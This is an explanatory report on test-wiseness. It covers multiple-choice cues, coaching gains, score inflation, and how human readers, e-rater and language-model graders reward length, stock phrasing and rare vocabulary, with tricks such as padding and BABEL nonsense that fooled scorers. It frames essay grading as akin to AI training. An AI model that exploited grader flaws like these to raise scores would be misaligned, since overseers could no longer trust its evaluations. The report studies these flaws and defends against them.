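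Differences between groups of students also suggest that people learn at least some cues separately. About 70% or more of Yang's students in Shanghai could use absurd, opposite and similar options, but only about a fifth did better than chance with absolute words. One skill could explain this if absolute words are the hardest cue. That explanation fits less well with a 1973 study by Lo and Slakter, in which 131 twelfth-grade pupils in Taiwan tended to choose the options with absolute words instead of eliminating them. This looks more like following a different rule than having less of the same skill, although Yang warns that translating the test into Chinese may have distorted the results.

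Test-wiseness is probably several skills that overlap a good deal. Someone who is good at using one cue is more likely than average to be good at using another, but it's far from certain. This evidence has little bearing on examiner modelling, because the longer option is always correct in Gibb's long-key questions.

### Questionnaires find different skills

Researchers who ask people about their exam habits find more factors. In 1985 Benson found four among 520 pupils in grades 4 to 6 and tentatively named them thoroughness, preparation, achievement motivation and perseverance. Alhasan found five in a 50-item questionnaire given to 472 students at Hama University in Syria, including exam preparation and time management. Nguyen's questionnaire has 11, and in 1996 Parham found 15 in a checklist of 78 strategies. Tunç and Şenel observed in *Development of test-taking strategies scale* (2021)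 that researchers still hadn't agreed on the dimensions after more than 25 years.

These studies are unlikely to agree while they analyse such different things. A questionnaire that asks about revision and checking answers can yield factors for revision and checking, whereas Gibb's test can't. What people report about their habits is also weak evidence of their skill, since many who say they look for clues may be bad at finding them. *Exploring the psychometric properties of the Testwiseness Rating Scale* (Ocheni and Wind, 2026) tried out the newest instrument on 300 students and found support for using it to measure test-wiseness. But this scale also relies on self-report, so it can't replace a test with planted cues.

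### Specific to the format, general across subjects

In 1988 Benson summarized test-wiseness as having several dimensions, being specific to question format, applying across subjects, and persisting over time. Yang accepts this summary with some caution. The claim about persistence has decent support, at least over two years of school.

Some test-wiseness is specific to a format by definition, such as picking the longest option on a multiple-choice exam. Pacing and checking help in almost any exam. It is a separate question whether people who are good at multiple-choice tricks are also good at essay tricks. Nguyen cites a 1996 study by Bridgeman and Morgan of able high school students, in which those who usually did better on essays than on multiple-choice tests did better on the essay part of an advanced placement exam, and the reverse held for the others. So students' strengths in a format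 do carry over from one exam to another, but this may have little to do with test-wiseness, because a student who writes slowly or argues badly would show the same pattern.

The rules of test-wiseness apply across subjects, and Millman's results support this. It is much less certain that a person will gain similar marks from them in every subject, because the gain also depends on partial knowledge, as it did with the Hemingway option in Yang's interviews.

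## How the skill is learned and how far it transfers

A pupil who has learned to distrust the word "always" in multiple-choice history questions might use that skill on other questions with the same cue, in another subject with the same format, or on a different test of the same ability. Each of these kinds of transfer needs its own evidence, because the skill can carry over to new questions and still be useless on a history exam with written answers, which has no options to reject.

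### Learning by taking tests

Test-wiseness increases with school grade, but this doesn't show that taking exams teaches the skill. Experiments with practice tests are more informative because researchers decide who gets the practice. In 1984 Kulik, Kulik and Bangert-Drowns combined 40 studies of people who took a practice test before the real one. *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025) reports that practice raised scores by 0.42 standard deviations when the practice test was identical to the real one, and by 0.23 when it was a different version.

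A gain of 0.23 standard deviations would lift an average student above about 59% of the others, and a gain of 0.42 above about 66%. So a little over half of the benefit remained when the questions changed, and the rest probably came from remembering particular questions. The part that remained need not involve cues, because people who have taken one version of a test know the instructions and how fast to work, which would help even on a flawless exam.

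The benefit of retaking tests also levels off quickly. A 2018 review by Scharfen and colleagues found that people who retook cognitive ability tests several times gained about half a standard deviation, with little improvement after the third attempt. If people had kept discovering new cues each time, their scores would probably have kept rising.

Researchers can study experience on a larger scale by comparing countries, since pupils in some countries grow up with multiple-choice exams and pupils in others hardly see them. In 1966 Millman and Setijadi gave American and Indonesian students three types of algebra question. According to Yang, the Indonesians had never taken a multiple-choice test, and the Americans had an advantage on the multiple-choice questions even after the researchers had shown the Indonesians how to choose and mark an answer. Long experience may teach something that a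 short explanation doesn't, but algebra scores alone can't show whether it was skill with cues, better pacing or more willingness to guess.

In a 1973 study in Taiwan, Lo and Slakter measured cue use directly. Pupils there scored lower than American pupils of the same age on all four cues tested, but were just as willing to take risks when answering. Five years later, Wu and Slakter tested 336 Chinese pupils in grades 5, 8 and 11. Willingness to take risks rose with grade among the Chinese pupils and fell among the Americans. They attributed this to teachers preparing the older Chinese pupils for highly competitive university entrance exams. If they were right, pupils learn the habits their exam system rewards, though this result concerns guessing rather than cues.

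Yang's warning about translation applies to both studies. Translation can weaken a cue or make it more obvious. Translating NBME's "osteo-" question into Chinese, for example, would make the cue obvious because the usual words for bone pain and for the correct answer share the character for bone. The questions may also have assumed familiarity with American culture. A low score in Taiwan could reflect either problem.

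Man (1990), in *Cross-cultural study of test-wiseness*, avoided translation by giving an English-language test to 41 Chinese students who had come to British Columbia from abroad, and compared them with Canadian students and Chinese immigrants. The foreign students scored close to what random guessing would produce, and Man concluded that they couldn't understand the questions well enough. Yang reports that the immigrants were as test-wise as the Canadians, so ethnicity is unlikely to explain the foreign students' low scores.

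Man also found that, among the Chinese students, those who had lived in Canada longer were more test-wise, but those with more experience of multiple-choice exams were not. This is some evidence against the idea that exposure alone teaches the skill. Time in Canada probably improved the students' English, which would help them use cues however many exams they had taken.

### Learning from lessons

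Lessons in test-wiseness work well when researchers test exactly what they taught. Gibb's trained students did much better than untrained ones on a test full of planted cues, so people can apply a cue they have learned to new questions. On ordinary exams, the gains are much smaller. In 1986 Scruggs, White and Bennion combined 24 studies of training in test-taking skills for elementary school pupils and found only a very small effect on standardised achievement tests. Longer programmes helped more, especially for the youngest pupils and those from poor families.

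An invented example shows why a good lesson might add so little. A pupil sits a 40-question exam and doesn't know the answers to 16 questions. Only four of the 16 contain a cue from the lesson, and using it raises the chance of a correct answer from a quarter to a half. The pupil gains one mark on average, or about 0.14 standard deviations if the exam's standard deviation is seven marks.

Lessons in general exam habits don't depend on flawed questions. In *Training Junior High School LD Students to Use a Test-Taking Strategy*, Lee and Alley (1981) matched 40 pupils with learning disabilities in grades 7 to 9 by grade and teacher, then randomly chose half to receive up to 20 half-hour lessons. The lessons taught a routine of scheduling time, looking for clue words, skipping hard questions, reading carefully, estimating answers and reviewing the work. On their next ordinary class test in English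 or social studies, the trained pupils averaged about 69 and the others 56.5, after adjustment for earlier scores.

That difference is about two thirds of a standard deviation, which is very large by the standards of this research. The untrained pupils went to their usual classes, so some of the gain may have come from ten hours of attention in a small group. Only 13 of the 20 trained pupils reached the target for applying the routine to regular class tests. The skills did carry over from a separate room to the pupils' normal classes. Lee and Alley concluded that they also carried over to new subjects, but to show that a skill learned in English helps in social studies, the researchers would have had to train pupils on one subject and test them on the other.

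Lee and Alley also measured the result only once. *The Effects of Test-Taking Instruction Upon the Test Scores of Students*, a thesis on pupils with learning disabilities, used 14 measurements and questioned whether the gains in earlier studies would have lasted. It recommended several follow-up tests, since one good result soon after a course may not predict performance on an exam the following year.

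### Coaching for the SAT

Researchers have studied coaching for the SAT for longer than almost any other kind of test preparation. Briggs (2005) counted about 30 reports on its effectiveness between 1953 and 1993, and 12 reviews of those reports. Briggs equates 10 points on one section of the SAT with about 0.1 standard deviations.

The main difficulty in measuring the effect of coaching is that students choose whether to be coached. Briggs (2001) explains in *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* that coached and uncoached students may differ in other ways that affect their scores. For example, a student who pays for a course may also study more at home. Studies that allow for such differences find modest effects. Briggs cites a 1999 study by Powers and Rock that estimated a gain of 13 to 18 points in mathematics. Becker's 1990 review found average gains of 0.16 standard deviations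 in mathematics and 0.09 in the verbal section, or about 16 and 9 points.

Education Week (2011) reports that Briggs later reviewed three national data sets and estimated the benefit of commercial coaching at about 30 points on the 1,600-point scale. Experiments may give somewhat higher figures. Montgomery and Lilly combined ten of them in 2012 and found gains of 23.5 points on the verbal section and 32.7 in mathematics. These gains are still well short of the hundreds of points students might hope for.

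Baydar (1990), in *Effects of Coaching on the Validity of the SAT*, distinguishes three sources of a coaching gain: familiarity with the test, better reasoning and comprehension, and test-specific tricks and strategies. An average gain alone does not show how much came from the tricks.

A small average gain from coaching may understate how much the tricks help. The studies compare coached students with students who didn't take the course, many of whom will have read a preparation booklet or picked up tricks from friends. If both groups already eliminate absurd options, the comparison can't measure how much that helps.

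### What 28 studies found

Hao and colleagues combined 28 studies that compared prepared students with a control group. The tests included the two main American admissions tests (the SAT and ACT), English proficiency exams and a few school exams. On average, preparation raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). With a gain of that size, an average student would score higher than about 60% of unprepared students.

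Effects vary a great deal around the average from programme to programme. Hao and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.37. If they follow a bell curve, about 95% of programmes would have effects between −0.47 and 0.99, and roughly a quarter would do nothing or lower scores. Hao and colleagues instead print a range of 0.62 to 2.69, which is what you get by converting −0.47 and 0.99 into ratios, but that conversion makes no sense for this kind of measure.

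The result most relevant to test-wiseness is that programmes teaching test-taking skills raised scores by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.05 for other programmes. Hao and colleagues counted guessing, using context clues, eliminating wrong answers, making notes in the margin and managing time as test-taking skills. The category therefore includes both using cues and habits that only keep students from losing marks they deserve.

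Those skills may not account for the whole difference. Nobody randomly assigned programmes to include them, and programmes that did may have differed in other ways. Courses that taught a broad area of knowledge without focusing on the test had an average effect of −0.04, compared with 0.32 for the most narrowly focused ones. If the broad courses also left out test-taking skills, their poor results would make those skills look more valuable. Hao and colleagues also examined more than two dozen characteristics, mostly one at a time, so one or two could easily look important by chance.

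Restricting the analysis to studies at low risk of bias slightly lowered the estimated advantage from teaching test-taking skills, from 0.31 to 0.27. The advantage was reported as still statistically significant, but the reported standard error of 0.17 is too large for that, since it implies a range from about −0.07 to 0.61. The advantage is probably real, but it is less certain than the contrast between 0.35 and 0.05 suggests.

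The review also corrects an older finding about training in broad cognitive skills. In 1983 Bangert-Drowns, Kulik and Kulik combined 30 controlled studies of coaching for achievement tests and found an average gain of 0.25, almost the same as in the new review. Short courses focused on the test added 0.17, longer ones with drill added 0.43, and training in broad cognitive skills added 0.66, but the last figure came from a single study. The new review has 14 results from seven studies of broad preparation, which show no gain on average.

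Extra practice didn't seem to help much by itself. Programmes with timed practice tests raised scores by 0.19 and those without by 0.29, a difference that could be due to chance. This doesn't contradict the older experiments on practice, because most of the programmes in the new review included teaching, and many students without timed tests still worked through sample questions. But it suggests that students gain more from being taught how to approach a test than from more practice.

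### Gains on a different test

Four of the studies also checked whether preparation for one test raised scores on another test in a similar domain. In one, students took a course for IELTS, an English proficiency exam, and then an online placement test from Oxford. In another, students learned rules for SAT essays and then wrote personal statements and complaint letters. Across five results from the four studies, the average effect on the other tests was 0.06, which was not statistically significant.

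The data are too limited to show that preparation teaches only tricks that work on one test. With a standard error of 0.08, the true effect on other tests could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.10 and 0.22, and four studies may not be enough to trust even that range. The upper end is close to the average gain of 0.26 on the tests students had prepared for. A fair comparison would also need the gains on the original tests in those same four studies, because courses that barely raised scores there would have had little to transfer.

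Even a precise figure would measure the transfer of score gains, which is different from the transfer of a cue skill. Suppose students learn in a course to eliminate two options with the same meaning. They gain marks on an exam with many such pairs but none on a second exam whose writers avoid them. Their score gain has not transferred, but they still have the skill and would use it if another pair appeared, though they would have no chance to use it in a complaint letter.

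Conversely, a course might teach students enough English to improve their scores on every English test without teaching them a single cue. The gain would transfer fully but have nothing to do with test-wiseness.

To test transfer directly, researchers could teach some students to use one cue in history, then give all the students a biology exam in which half the questions contained that cue. If the trained students outscored the others only on the questions with the cue, the skill would have transferred. If they outscored them on both halves, they probably learned something more general, such as pacing.

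### Score inflation

Schools offer much larger examples of gains that don't carry over. Researchers usually look for score inflation by comparing gains on a test that matters to schools with gains on a second test of similar content that teachers have little reason to prepare students for.

In 1991 Daniel Koretz, Linn, Dunbar and Shepard studied an American school district that had replaced its standardised test. Third-grade mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovered over the next few years. The researchers then gave a sample of pupils the old test, and they scored about half a school year lower on it than pupils had when it was the official test. Scores on the new test had recovered because the pupils, or their teachers, had got used to it, not because the pupils had become better at mathematics.

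Statewide results suggest the same thing. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, required American states to test pupils regularly and hold schools responsible for the results. Eduwonkette notes in *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation* (2008) that state test scores then rose significantly more than scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with no consequences for schools. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that some of the most serious inflation in the research came from KIRIS, Kentucky's testing programme in the 1990s.

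Phelps disputes this explanation in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, calling the evidence that high stakes inflate scores "less than abundant" and complaining that the 1991 study identified neither the district nor the tests. Phelps puts more weight on cheating by teachers and school officials, which would also raise scores on the official test but not on other tests. A page in the Nonpartisan Education Review adds that experiments on coaching find modest effects, not the very large ones Koretz describes.

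The last objection holds if inflation comes mainly from test-taking tricks, because a coaching course that adds a quarter of a standard deviation can't explain a much larger rise. But teachers have all year, and they can drop topics that the test rarely covers. Koretz counts dropping topics as part of the explanation for inflation, and coaching experiments don't measure its effect. The disagreement over cheating is harder to settle from score gaps alone, because cheating and narrow teaching produce the same gap.

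### Gains on predictable questions

Narrow teaching works only if teachers can predict the test. Koretz told Education Week that preparation can inflate scores only if the test's content, format, style or scoring is somewhat predictable, and that it usually is. In *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, Koretz (2005) argues that scores can be inflated even when the test matches the official curriculum.

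If a curriculum has 50 topics and the test covers the same 20 every year, a teacher who spends all year on those 20 will get excellent scores from pupils who know nothing about the other 30. Every question is fair and every correct answer reflects real knowledge, but anyone who takes the scores as a measure of the whole curriculum will be badly misled.

Jennings and Bearak's *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* found evidence of this in three states' mathematics and reading tests. The tests repeatedly covered some parts of the curriculum and consistently left others out. Pupils did better on questions about the parts that had made up more of the test in earlier years, which suggests that teachers had concentrated on them. This isn't proof, because test writers may prefer topics more central to the subject, which teachers would spend longer on anyway.

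This kind of inflation is different from test-wiseness. The pupils have learned something about the subject, although less than the score implies, and they may not recognise any cues. A rise on one test but not another therefore doesn't measure how much pupils rely on tricks.

Researchers know much less about score inflation from predictable formats and wording. The US government's Institute of Education Sciences funded a project on more effective test-based accountability, in which researchers planned to look for predictable patterns in tests and compare gains on different parts of them. Koretz said in 2020, in a remark quoted by the Nonpartisan Education Review, that researchers had still learned very little about which patterns give the most opportunity for inflation.

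### When a cue skill should carry over

The clearest requirement for transfer is that the tests share a format, and Hao and colleagues' results loosely fit this. Preparation raised scores by 0.30 on tests with multiple-choice questions and by 0.08 on tests without them. That difference could be due to chance, and the tests differed in many other ways, so the reasoning for this requirement is more convincing than the evidence from these results.

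Smith's convergence training raised verbal SAT scores but not mathematics scores, probably because the test writers made the distractors differently in the two sections. This is one experiment with a suspiciously large gain, but it comes closer than the coaching reviews to showing that a cue skill transfers only to questions that contain the cue, even when the format is the same. A change of subject needn't matter much, judging by Millman's tests.

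People also have to learn the cue, and they don't seem to learn it reliably from experience alone. Published lists of advice omitted the Underdog strategy, for example, and adults missed the Wikipedia cue. Explicit teaching is more reliable, at least for fairly obvious cues such as a grammatical mismatch, as Gibb's trained students showed.

Feedback should help too, especially with examiner modelling, but the evidence is poor. The closest comparison in Hao and colleagues' review is of programmes in which students analysed test papers, studied marking schemes and assessed their own answers. Those programmes raised scores by 0.30, compared with 0.21 for the rest, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The category also included managing study time. The students were preparing for a single large exam, so the comparison can't show how well someone who had studied one examiner would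 do with another.

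## Written answers and the habits of essay graders

The writers of a multiple-choice exam decide the correct answers in advance, so a test-wise student has to look for flaws in the questions. With an essay, a grader has to judge the answer, so the student can look for flaws in the grader's judgment instead, which makes essay exams more like AI training.

### How graders score an essay

A scoring rubric describes the qualities an essay needs to earn each score. A grader using a holistic rubric gives the whole essay one score, while a grader using an analytic rubric gives separate scores for qualities such as grammar and organisation. The GRE, an American admissions test for postgraduate study, has used a holistic scale from 1 to 6. Originally, two trained readers scored each essay and ETS, the test's publisher, averaged their scores. A third reader stepped in if the two scores differed by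 more than a point.

Human readers are expensive, so ETS developed a scoring program called e-rater. It measures features such as organisation, grammatical errors and level of vocabulary, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. ETS finds the weights by regression, choosing those that best predict the scores human readers gave to earlier essays. If those readers favoured long essays, the program will tend to score them higher too. It can also make errors that don't come from the readers, because a feature such as average word length is only an indirect measure of good writing.

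*Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010) tested whether the scoring program e-rater could use one set of weights for every topic. Across 113 GRE topics that asked for an opinion on an issue, e-rater's scores correlated with a human reader's at 0.79, compared with 0.74 between two human readers. Adding two features based on each topic's vocabulary raised e-rater's correlation only to 0.80. Readers therefore seem to apply much the same standards to every topic. The researchers inferred that readers took little account of content, but that probably goes too far, since vocabulary is a crude measure of content.

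### The e-rater challenge

ETS also studied how easily people could mislead the program. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited experts to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. The 27 participants included linguistics professors, students and ETS's own writing assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for. Two trained readers, who didn't know what each writer was attempting, scored the same essays.

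The writers expected e-rater to overrate 30 of their essays, and Powers and colleagues found that it overrated 26 of them, eight by two points or more. The writers expected it to underrate another 24, but it underrated only 10 of those. The difference may be partly because e-rater gave strange essays overly high scores in general, which would have made predictions of overrating come true more often whatever the writers did.

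The largest gaps came from essays that repeated the same paragraphs. Essays with faulty logic could also score well if they had relevant words and complex sentences. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the US National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), e-rater underrated some essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

On these essays the two readers' scores correlated at 0.82, but e-rater's scores correlated with theirs at only about 0.4. E-rater does far better on ordinary essays because length, vocabulary and sound reasoning usually go together in them, so a program can measure the first two and still rank the essays about right, but in the experts' essays these qualities did not go together. This is a good reason not to judge a scoring program only by how well it matches human scores on ordinary work. Les Perelman of MIT, a long-standing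 critic of automated scoring, makes a similar point in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*. He observes that advocates of automated scoring first defended it by citing its agreement with human scores, and that this proved insufficient.

### Length

Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, studied 1,000 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10, which human readers had scored from 1 to 6. The scores correlated with length at 0.73. The shortest fifth of the essays averaged 1.9 and the longest fifth 4.1.

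They then scored the essays by length alone, using 100 essays with human scores to work out which lengths went with which scores. They measured agreement with the human readers by quadratic weighted kappa, where 0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Length alone reached 0.69. The best of 18 language models with published weights, given the rubric but no scored examples, reached 0.60. Two human readers reach about 0.75. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since the length rule learned from 100 human scores, but when the three best models had the same help, their average was only 0.62.

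Rangel and Davalos got the closest match to human readers by combining the models' scores with length. In one version of the calculation, with *m* as the average score from the three models and *w* as the number of words:

predicted value = −6.91 + 0.57*m* + 1.39 ln(*w*)

Doubling the length of an essay adds 1.39 × ln 2, or 0.96, to this value, while an extra point from all three models adds only 0.57. Adjacent cut-offs between scores are 0.65 to 0.95 apart. So if one essay is twice as long as another and the models score them equally, the longer one will usually have a predicted human score at least one level higher.

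None of this proves that readers reward length itself. Fluent writers produce more words in the time allowed, pupils who try harder write more, and a longer essay has room for more reasons and examples. Two studies tried to allow for this:

- *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (2020) found that length affected the scores of highly trained raters even after accounting for the writers' language proficiency.
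- Rangel and Davalos found that the correlation between length and human scores fell only from 0.73 to 0.64 when they controlled for the score of a typical language model.

These results make it likely that readers give length some undeserved credit, though neither control is perfect. Two equally proficient writers may put in different amounts of effort, and a language model may not detect merits that a reader sees in a long essay.

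Researchers can separate the effect of length from the writer's fluency and effort by lengthening an essay without improving it. In 2025, Ravindran and Choi added a second copy of the text to each essay and found that an automated scorer gave the doubled essays an average of 0.93 points more on a six-point scale, even though they contained nothing new.

In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) repeated the experiment on a newer system and got the opposite result. Their system uses language models to pick out features of short answers about situations at work or college, then combines the features by regression. Copying the answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82 on a five-point scale. Adding a summary of the situation made answers 77% longer but left the average almost unchanged, at 3.12. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, and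 they designed the system to measure skills such as teamwork rather than writing. Their results show that automated scoring can avoid rewarding padding, but they don't establish this for every system that uses language models.

When language models score essays directly, their scores usually depend less on length than human readers' scores do. For the typical model that Rangel and Davalos tested, scores correlated with length at 0.42. That model scored the shortest fifth of essays half a point higher than the human readers did, and the longest fifth 0.8 points lower. If the readers were overrating length, the models may have followed the rubric more closely.

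The pattern doesn't always hold. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also found that a model was less sensitive to length than human readers were on this kind of essay, but slightly more sensitive than they were on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English. Rangel and Davalos note that earlier research found that language models tend to prefer longer answers when they judge the output of other AI systems.

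### Stock structure and memorised text

Some candidates compose much of their essay before a writing exam, using sentences that would fit almost any topic. Testing researchers call such text shell language. An example is "Although this question has divided people for generations, a closer look at both sides will reveal where the truth lies."

Shell language is hard to penalise because good essays contain similar phrases. *Identifying High-Level Organizational Elements in Argumentative Discourse* (Madnani, Heilman and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes the language that states a writer's claims and evidence from the language that organises them. A good argument needs both, but a shell supplies only the organising language.

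The best evidence that shells may mislead a scoring program comes from GRE candidates in mainland China. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) found that e-rater gave their issue essays an average of 3.74, while human readers gave them 3.29. In most other countries the two averages were nearly the same, and in Taiwan, where candidates share a language with the mainland, the gap was much smaller. The paper suggests that mainland coaching schools taught candidates to memorise long passages of generic, grammatical text. The mainland gap was also smaller on essays that had to analyse a particular argument, where generic text is harder to fit in.

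Memorisation may not explain the whole gap. Ramineni, Williamson and Weng (2014), in *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans*, found that candidates from mainland China also wrote longer essays than average and made more language errors. Expert readers reviewed the essays on which e-rater and human scores differed most, and concluded that e-rater overvalued length and penalised errors too little. Either flaw in its scoring would have raised these candidates' scores even if they had memorised nothing.

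Human readers seem harder to impress with shell language. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) developed a program to detect it, ran the program on more than 200,000 GRE essays, and had some of the essays rescored. They found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores. The new scores were lower, but the researchers treated this as a separate effect of general leniency in the first scoring.

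In the system that Walsh and Ivan tested, adding a stock sentence that promised to approach the situation respectfully and without judgement raised the average score slightly, from 3.11 to 3.28. Part of that gain may be deserved, since respect is relevant to a test of how people treat each other. But a candidate could add the sentence to every answer without having thought about any of them.

### Rare vocabulary and nonsense

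Essays with long and unusual words tend to get higher scores from human readers. *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality* found that the best predictors of readers' ratings were complex sentences, varied vocabulary and rare words. None of 26 measures of cohesion (how well the parts of a text connect) was related to the ratings. As with length, the higher scores may be partly deserved, because better writers tend to know more words.

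NCTE notes that some scoring programs may measure vocabulary by the average length of the words and how often each word appears in a large collection of texts. A program can calculate both without checking whether the words make sense together.

Perelman exploited this with the BABEL Generator, a program that writes grammatical nonsense. Given the keyword "privacy", it produced an essay containing the sentence "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." Curmudgucation (2014), an education blog, reports that a commercial scoring program gave the essay 5.4 out of 6, with strong marks for "focus and meaning". In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman writes that several scoring programs gave such essays high scores.

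No student wrote BABEL's essays, so a student's fluency or hard work can't explain their scores. The scores are therefore better evidence of a fault in the grader than a correlation between vocabulary and ratings is. But they don't show how much of the fault concerns vocabulary, because the essays are also long and grammatical.

Walsh and Ivan isolated wording better by having a language model rewrite each answer in simpler or harder language while keeping its meaning. Answers at about a third-grade reading level averaged 2.89, and those at about a thirteenth-grade level averaged 3.22. The difference is modest for a ten-grade gap, and some of it may have come from details lost in the simplest versions, which were also the shortest.

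### Neat handwriting

Favoring neat handwriting is the habit that most clearly depends on who is grading. In 1972 Huck and Bounds asked people with neat and messy handwriting to score essays that differed in content and neatness. Graders with neat handwriting gave higher marks to neat essays, while those with messy handwriting didn't distinguish between neat and messy essays.

Readers' expectations of a student also affect the marks they give. In 1979 Chase gave readers essays with identical content in good or poor handwriting, along with information about the supposed students' past achievement. Readers who expected a strong student gave higher marks, and the effect seemed stronger when the handwriting was poor. They may have filled in what they couldn't read with what they expected to find.

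Neither human readers nor scoring programs can favor neat handwriting when essays are typed, so typing removes that advantage without anyone having to retrain the readers.

### Screening automated scores

ETS responded to the e-rater challenge by adding checks for the tricks it had revealed. Later versions of e-rater flag very repetitive essays and send them to human readers instead of scoring them. ETS also added flags for unusual length and irrelevant material. *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) reports that the flags caught 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that human readers had scored zero. Most of those were presumably blank, off topic or otherwise hopeless, so the figures don't show how well the flags would catch a skilful attempt to mislead the program.

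The more important safeguard was that e-rater never contributed directly to a GRE score. One person read the essay, and that person's score stood if e-rater's was within half a point of it. Otherwise a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores. Ramineni and colleagues expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need a second reader.

This protects well against essays that mislead only the program, because the human reader's lower score triggers another human reading. It protects much less when the reader and the program tend to make the same mistake. If both overrate a long essay by a point, their scores match and nobody reads it again. A second human reader who also favours length might not help much either.

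To counter memorised text, ETS also developed software to find passages that closely resembled another candidate's essay, and wrote more specific instructions for each topic so that general answers would be less suitable. Attali and colleagues tested the new instructions on 17,356 essays and found that e-rater agreed with human readers about as well as before. They didn't measure whether candidates relied less on memorised text.

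Cahill, Chodorow and Flor built a separate detector for BABEL's nonsense essays, presented in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018). Their 2023 patent describes training it on both nonsense essays and essays that people wrote in good faith, so that it learns which features distinguish them. They see such work as ongoing, with developers responding to each new strategy as it appears.

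Perelman objects that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", because no student could use BABEL during an exam. BABEL was meant to show that students could put the features a scoring program checks for into any essay, however incoherent. His criticism of the detector seems right, because a detector trained on one generator's output may recognise that generator's essays and still leave the scoring formula as easy to exploit as before. The detector would have some value if candidates memorised similar nonsense in advance, but there is little evidence that they do.

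### One rule for every grader, or a different rule for each

The habits differ in how widely graders share them, which affects whether a student could use one rule everywhere.

| Habit | Human readers | e-rater and similar programs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding length | Strong link with scores, probably not all deserved | Yes | Usually weaker than in people; one system penalised copied text |
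| Rewarding stock structure | No effect found on GRE scores | Probably | Slight effect in one system |
| Rewarding rare vocabulary | Linked with higher ratings | High scores even for nonsense | Small effect in one system |
| Rewarding neat handwriting | Some readers | Not with typed text | Not with typed text |

Favoring longer essays comes closest to a shared flaw. Human scores rose with length on all seven topics that Rangel and Davalos studied, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.80. But a student who padded every essay would gain less with most language models than with e-rater, and could lose marks under a system like Walsh and Ivan's.

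Language models also share some grading habits. All 18 models that Rangel and Davalos tested on the full set kept their scores too close to the middle of the scale and gave long essays less credit than people did. Models from the same family agreed with each other more (typical kappa 0.63) than models from different families (0.52). A writer who had learned to score well with one model might therefore do better with others in its family than with an unrelated model, though some of that agreement must come from judging the essays correctly.

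No study appears to have tested whether writers learn one rule for all graders or adapt to each. The e-rater challenge comes closest to showing examiner modelling, since the experts used a description of a particular grader to predict its mistakes. But the researchers gave them the description, so they didn't have to work out the grader's habits from scores. They also never had to write for another grader with different habits.

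The behaviour of the GRE candidates from mainland China is harder to interpret. If they did memorise generic passages, they were using a fixed strategy that worked better on e-rater than on the human readers whose scores counted. That looks like a failure to adapt, but it might have been a sensible choice for a candidate with weak English if the alternative was a short, error-filled essay that human readers would have marked even lower.

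## How test designers reduced the payoff

ETS could add checks for essay tricks only after somebody had discovered them. Designers of multiple-choice exams have more control because they choose the questions, the order of the options and the marking rules in advance. They can remove a cue, make it an unreliable guide to the answer, or change the expected score from guessing. They can also leave the exam as it is and teach everybody the trick.

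### Writing questions without cues

The most obvious remedy is to tell question writers what to avoid. *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) compiles 31 guidelines from 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews. An online summary, *Haladyna (2002)*, lists six kinds of clue that writers should avoid, including absolute words and absurd options.

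Another guideline on the list is to base distractors on students' typical errors. This is more useful than a ban because it gives writers a source for the third or fourth distractor. It may also weaken convergence, as in the Ohio question about the repair bill.

Agreement among textbooks is weak evidence that a rule works, though, as key balancing showed.

Designers can also try out questions without the passage or the stem, then rewrite those that too many people get right. This catches cues that nobody has thought to list, but it can miss cues that the people or models taking the trial don't notice. For example, a stronger AI model got past Ovcharov's screening of the Ukrainian law questions. Such trials can also flag good questions if people answer them by reasoning instead of using a cue.

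A more drastic remedy is to remove the options, so that examinees can't simply pick the longest one. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, recommend asking AI models for short written answers, as many school exams do. But somebody then has to judge whether each answer is right, which brings back the problem of graders' habits. Questions that begin "Which of these best..." also make no sense without their options.

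### Two exams with fewer flaws

Medical graduates in Spain compete for specialist training through a national exam called the MIR, which counts for 90% of their total score. *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties* (Rodríguez-Díez, Alegre and colleagues, 2016) examined 1,143 questions from the 2009 to 2013 exams. Five doctors divided the questions by specialty and looked for 18 kinds of flaw.

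Flaws that could help a test-wise candidate affected 30% of the questions in 2009 and 20% in 2012 and 2013. In 2009 the right answer was most often option 3 or 4, but this pattern had disappeared a year later. Right answers that were longer or more specific than the wrong ones also became rarer, but implausible options did not become rarer and still affected 10% to 15% of questions.

Rodríguez-Díez and colleagues think the exam's organisers probably got better at selecting questions. That would explain why some flaws persisted, because a reviewer can spot an overlong correct answer in seconds but has to think of a better option to replace an implausible one.

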